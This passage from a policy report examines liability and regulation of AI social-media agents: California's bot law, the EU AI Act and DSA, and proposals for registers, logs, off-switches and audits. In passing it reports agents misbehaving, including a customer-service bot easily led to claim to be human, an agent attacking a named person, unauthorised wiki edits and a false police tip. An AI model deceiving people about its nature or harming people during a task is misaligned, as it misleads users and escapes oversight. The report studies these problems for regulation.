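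Sometimes nobody in the chain will be both liable and able to pay. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) distinguishes approaches based on blame and deterrence, markets, and quick relief for victims. A compensation fund paid for by agent hosts would be one form of relief. It would help Marsh but give anonymous operators no reason to be more careful.

The developer of an open-weight model can't intervene once people have downloaded it, so any carelessness by the developer must have happened before release, for example in testing the model or choosing its safeguards. An operator who removes those safeguards is an obvious person to blame, but Ayres and Balkin hold designers responsible for foreseeable misuse, and developers know that some people will remove the safeguards.

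On its own, that principle could make the developer liable for almost anything a modified model did. A court deciding negligence would also consider how useful the open model was to everyone else and whether stronger safeguards would have survived modification. If the operator could easily have made the same post with another model, Marsh would struggle to prove that this developer's choices caused the harm.

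Causation is even harder to establish when a group of agents is involved. Suppose one agent misreads a web page and notes in a shared file that a competitor paid Marsh. A second agent turns the note into a post, and 40 others repost it. If one operator runs all 42, as OpenAI did with the thousands of agents on the German wiki, Marsh has a single defendant and doesn't need to divide the blame among the agents. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) concludes that the ultimate principal is always a human, but if each agent has a different operator, there would be 42 principals and Marsh would have to divide the blame among them.

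Section 230 protects users as well as platforms, and the California Supreme Court has applied it to a person who reposted someone else's article. The 40 operators whose agents only reposted the accusation might therefore be immune. The first agent's operator could argue that the note was never meant for the public. The second agent's operator may then be the only one left to hold liable. Under common law, the original publisher of a defamatory statement is generally liable for repetition that was reasonably foreseeable. If 100 people saw the original post and 9,900 saw the reposts, this operator could owe damages for all 10,000 readers, even though the mistake began with another person's agent.

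## Rules on disclosure, access and oversight

Robin Marsh could sue only after the false post had caused harm. Other rules apply before any harm occurs, and most of them concern disclosure, so that people can tell when they are dealing with a bot.

### California's bot law

Since July 2019, California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* has made it illegal to use a bot to deceive someone in California online in certain cases. The law applies only if the user intends to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity and to deceive them about the content of the message, in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under this law.

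Many undisclosed bots don't meet these conditions. The University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit weren't trying to sell anything or influence an election, so the law would not have covered them even if all their readers had lived in California. The law would also be hard to use against an operator who never reads an agent's posts, because that operator can deny knowingly deceiving anyone about the posts' content.

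The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* leaves another gap by defining a bot as an automated account whose posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". An operator who approves each post could argue that the posts result from a person, even though a model wrote them.

The California Legislature's *California § 17942* (2018) exempts platforms and web hosts from any duties under the law. According to Epiq, a legal services company, legislators dropped provisions that would have required companies to let users report bots, decide within 72 hours whether to act, and send the details to the state's attorney general. The law firm Perkins Coie (2019) says that individuals can't sue under the law, but the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law. There seems to be no publicly known case of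 the attorney general doing so.

In 2025 California legislators tried to broaden the law. *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have covered any autonomous bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, whatever its purpose. It would have required the bot to disclose that it was a bot in its first message and to answer truthfully if anyone asked. Each violation could have brought a $1,000 penalty. The bill passed the Assembly, but a committee shelved it in August 2025.

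Making a bot answer truthfully about whether it is an AI is harder than adding a label. *AB 410* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a WIRED test of a customer service bot from Bland AI. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but the testers easily got it to claim to be human.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU's rules cover far more bots, because they don't depend on an intention to deceive. The AI Act divides the duties between providers and deployers, and one company can be both. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system for anything other than purely personal, non-professional purposes.

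The duties that matter most for social bots are in Article 50. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives these dates:

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated content in a form that software can detect | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
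| Label deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems. In Article 50, it delayed only the requirement to mark content, by four months.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the first duty directly to agents and list bots on social networks among the systems it covers. An agent must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that can't tell in advance whether its agent will interact with people must design it to identify itself whenever such interaction is reasonably likely. A notice in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is a vague word such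 as "assistant". The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was recognisably an AI but never named its operator, so it would have met only half of the disclosure requirement.

The part about naming the operator has a weak legal basis, because Article 50 requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI, and the guidelines aren't binding. The legal publisher Conventus Law points out that the AI Act never uses the word "agent", and that the Commission considered adding agents through the Omnibus but decided not to. A provider that refused to disclose whom its agent worked for would have a reasonable argument in court.

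The labelling duty does not apply to text that a person has reviewed if someone also takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts. If the flood agent worked in Hamburg and posted 600 warnings a month, checking each for five minutes at $15 an hour would cost $750 a month. A label costs almost nothing, so most operators will presumably add one and skip the review. Readers would then know the text was AI-generated, but it would get no more human checking than before.

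Several other exceptions matter for social bots:

- **Personal use:** Someone who uses an AI system in a purely personal capacity has no labelling duty. According to heise's *AI Transparency*, an earlier draft would have required labels on private posts that could influence political opinion. The final guidelines instead list deepfakes that individuals share on social media in a personal capacity as exempt.
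- **Research:** The Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The guidelines' example is a study of whether people can distinguish an AI from a human in conversation. An experiment like Zurich's might therefore escape Article 50, although research ethics and data protection rules would still apply.
- **Open models:** Free and open-source systems have to comply, but a model released on its own, as a component for others to build on, does not.

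Providers and deployers that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. The Commission's AI Office is responsible instead if the same company provides both the model and the system, or if the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, has published an explanation of the duty that mentions agents. The rules have applied for only four months, so it is too early to judge how well authorities will enforce them.

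### The Digital Services Act

Platforms that only carry other people's AI posts have duties under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), not under Article 50. The act has special rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

These platforms must assess the risks their services pose to society, including risks to elections. The assessment must consider deliberate manipulation through "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service", according to the text reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. PPC Land reports that platforms must repeat the assessment every year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, while considering the effect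 on users' rights, because removing too much is also a risk.

The Act also gives approved researchers a right to request data from these platforms. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data and for selling blue ticks that misled users about which accounts X had verified.

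None of this prohibits social bots or requires a platform to catch every one. A platform could assess the risk properly, take sensible measures and still have thousands of undisclosed agents. These special rules do not apply to smaller services, including most Mastodon servers.

### Official standards for agents

Governments have also begun to write guidance specifically for agents. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and permissions before they deploy it, give the agent an identity linked to someone responsible, and decide which actions need a person's approval. It also advises them to check that this oversight stays effective, which addresses the problem of rubber-stamping.

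The US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, control what they may do and trace their actions back to a person.

Both efforts are voluntary and mainly concern organisations that want to control their own agents. They could still influence court rulings, because a company that ignored widely accepted advice on permissions would find it harder to show it had taken reasonable care.

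### One undisclosed agent on a foreign server

Suppose an operator outside the US and the EU builds an agent on an open-weight model and runs it on a server in their own country. The agent has one account on X, poses as a local voter, and argues about politics with people in California and Germany.

| Rule | Who breaks it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | The operator, but only if they knowingly deceive people in order to influence a vote | California's attorney general |
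| AI Act: tell people they are dealing with an AI | Probably the operator, as the agent's provider | A German authority |
| AI Act: label text on matters of public interest | The operator, unless the activity is purely personal | A German authority |
| Digital Services Act | Probably nobody, on the evidence of one account | The European Commission, against X |
| Singapore's framework and US standards work | Nobody, because they are voluntary | Nobody |

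The AI Act covers this operator despite the foreign server, because it applies to people outside the EU who direct an AI system's output into the EU. If the operator is a political enthusiast acting purely for themselves, they don't have to label the posts, but because they built the agent, they may still have to make it identify itself as AI. The guidelines don't address this combination.

Finding the operator is the harder problem. EU authorities can order a platform to hand over information about a particular user, but that information may not identify an operator who used a false name and a rented server. Even with the right name, a German authority would need another country's help to collect a fine from an operator abroad. The most likely penalty is that X suspends the account under its own rules.

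Disclosure laws are much easier to enforce against identifiable businesses. An agent host such as iLands has known founders, a public website and paying customers, so an authority could require it to make thousands of agents identify themselves at once. This could well reduce confusion in daily life, but it would do little about foreign influence campaigns.

### What further rules could add

A bot label doesn't show who set an agent's goal, whether anyone approved its posts or whether anyone is watching it. Several proposals would address these questions more directly.

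| Proposal | Question it addresses | Main cost | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of operators | Who set the goal? | Loss of anonymity | Activists, privacy groups, hobbyists |
| Logs of agents' actions | All three, but mostly afterwards | Stored copies of other people's messages | Privacy groups, agent hosts |
| A working means of stopping the agent | Who could stop it? | Somebody has to be reachable | Small operators, open-source projects |
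| Incident reports with deadlines | Who could see it? | Staff time, bad publicity and legal risk | AI companies |
| Limits on write access | Who approved each act? | Useful bots may have to stop posting | Bot makers, agent hosts |
| Researchers' access to platform data | Who could see it? | Users' privacy and platforms' money | Platforms |
| Audits of platforms' detection | Who could see it and stop it? | Testing, and the risk of political misuse | Platforms, some politicians |

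A register would have to record clients as well as operators. The influence service that ran on Claude worked for at least four clients, and an entry for the service alone would not have revealed who wanted the posts. The European Commission suggests that digital identity wallets, which store electronic proofs of identity, could verify an agent's identity and what it is authorized to do. That would make registration easier for honest operators. Dishonest operators would stay off the register unless platforms blocked unregistered agents from posting, and platforms would need to detect those agents to block them.

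Logs are cheap to store. The example campaign of 1,000 accounts used 6 billion text tokens a month, or 24 gigabytes at about four characters per token, which would cost roughly 50 cents a month to store at typical cloud prices. Privacy is a bigger concern, because a full log contains everything the agent read, including private messages from people who never agreed to have them kept. A sensible rule might require operators to keep the instructions, actions and approvals for a year but delete most of other people's writing much sooner. A dishonest operator could still alter the log, so copies held by an agent host or a hosted model's developer would be better evidence.

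### Stopping agents and reporting incidents

Four agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index have no documented off-switch, so they might not meet a duty to keep a working one. Most of the Index's 30 agents did not disclose by default that they were AI, and 25 of the developers' entries included no results from internal safety tests. Some of these developers may have run tests, but regulators can't check results that haven't been published.

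An off-switch also works only if somebody uses it, and the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh was slow to do so. A rule could require operators to respond to a serious complaint within an hour, but paying a person $15 an hour to be available at all times would cost $10,800 a month, which would end most volunteer projects. A cheaper rule would make the agent stop posting automatically if its operator had not checked in for a day. This would stop agents that their owners had forgotten, though it would not have stopped one whose operator was present but careless.

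California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, generally gives developers of the most advanced AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. It defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would probably not cover a false police tip that a spam filter caught, or a flood of edits on an old wiki. A rule for social bots would need a lower threshold, such as an unauthorised attempt to write to someone else's site.

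A deadline that starts when the company notices an incident also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. A better rule would keep the deadline but also require companies to review what their agents send to outside sites, perhaps weekly. Such reviews could have exposed both the police tip and the wiki edits much sooner. AI companies could reasonably object that if the reporting threshold is too low, regulators would receive too many reports of trivial mistakes.

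### Access for agents, researchers and auditors

Limits on write access reduce the number of actions that need approval. A new agent might be limited to 20 posts a day, or need a person's consent before it names anybody. These limits would cause the most trouble when a useful bot is busiest. During the Jakarta floods, an agent limited to 20 replies a day would have needed 1,000 days to answer 20,000 posts, so emergency services would need an exemption. Platforms could also use safety as an excuse to exclude a competitor's agents, much as Perplexity suspects Amazon of protecting its advertising, which is a good reason for a regulator to review any limits that the law requires.

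Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms or regulators require detectors that run continuously and are publicly audited. The detectors would look for unnatural coordination rather than judge whether posts were true. Platforms would promptly disclose when they had flagged an account for coordinated behaviour and would have a process for dealing with mistakes. Independent researchers would get access to data, with privacy protections.

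An audit should measure how many people a detector wrongly flags, as well as how many bots it catches. Suppose a platform says that it wrongly flags no more than one person in 2,000. If an auditor tests $n$ accounts known to belong to people and finds no wrong flags, the chance of this happening when the true rate is one in 2,000 is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2000}\right)^n$$

This falls to 5% at about 6,000 accounts, so a convincing test needs at least that many. It also needs people who write in different languages and hold different views, because the Telegram detectors treated groups unevenly.

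Platforms have some reason to resist these mandates. Schroeder and colleagues note that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and that users often can't recognise bots well enough to leave a platform that has too many. They also expect resistance from politicians, who are often among the most prolific sources of manipulative content, and warn that governments could misuse the mandates to punish platforms selectively. They suggest, among other measures, excluding platforms that don't comply from advertising markets or app stores. This might work faster than fines, but it would give a few app stores and advertising companies a lot of power over what people can say online.

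They also propose an international network of universities, nonprofits and other institutions to collect evidence about influence campaigns. Its verified reports could help settle disputes such as how much of the Iranian campaign agents ran. The network would need platforms and governments to share evidence that they now mostly keep private.

Continuously checking for coordination would not find the single agent on the foreign server, because it has no partners. Schroeder and colleagues accept that no defence will catch everything and aim instead to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover. That is realistic for campaigns with many accounts, but less so for one persistent agent.

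### The case for anonymous and automated speech

Rules about bots can also restrict people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote to California's legislators that requiring every bot to disclose itself, including harmless ones, would serve no significant interest and would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered both claims debatable.

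EFF's argument is strongest for scripted bots, whose messages are written by people. Peta Bencana wrote every reply its flood bot sent, so a law that controlled those replies would control the nonprofit's own speech. EFF adds that people also write the code for more sophisticated chatbots. The committee replied that programmers don't determine a language model's output in the same way, because the model learns from data and can produce things nobody intended.

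The committee cites a 2024 opinion by US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in which she suggests that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI system makes more of the decisions itself. It also quotes law professor Cass Sunstein, who doubts that AI has free speech rights of its own but accepts that restrictions on AI speech might violate people's rights. If protection depends on human direction, an agent that carefully expresses its operator's opinions would have more of it than one told only to "sway opinion in American cities". Courts would then have to examine how much a person directed each agent, and could use the operator's logs as evidence.

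An operator who claims an agent's posts as their own speech has to show that they largely determined what the agent said. If one of those posts is defamatory, the same evidence makes it harder for the operator to argue that the agent acted on its own.

A requirement to disclose that an account is a bot is fairly mild, because it doesn't restrict what the bot can post. The committee notes that US courts often uphold disclosure requirements for this reason. The risk is greater when a law also requires the operator's name. Someone who criticises a violent government may use an agent to translate posts or keep an account active, and naming that person could put them in danger. Schroeder and colleagues also point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, and that someone can hijack a verified account. They suggest letting people verify their identity but post anonymously,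 with repeated checks to catch stolen accounts.

They also see good uses for personal agents that are open about being AI, such as helping people join public debate when they lack the time or don't speak the language well. A rule that treated all automated political speech as manipulation would silence these people too. The case for compulsory disclosure is therefore strongest for agents that post without a person's approval and that readers could mistake for a human. For most of these agents, a visible bot label would be enough, and the platform could keep the operator's name private unless a court ordered its release.
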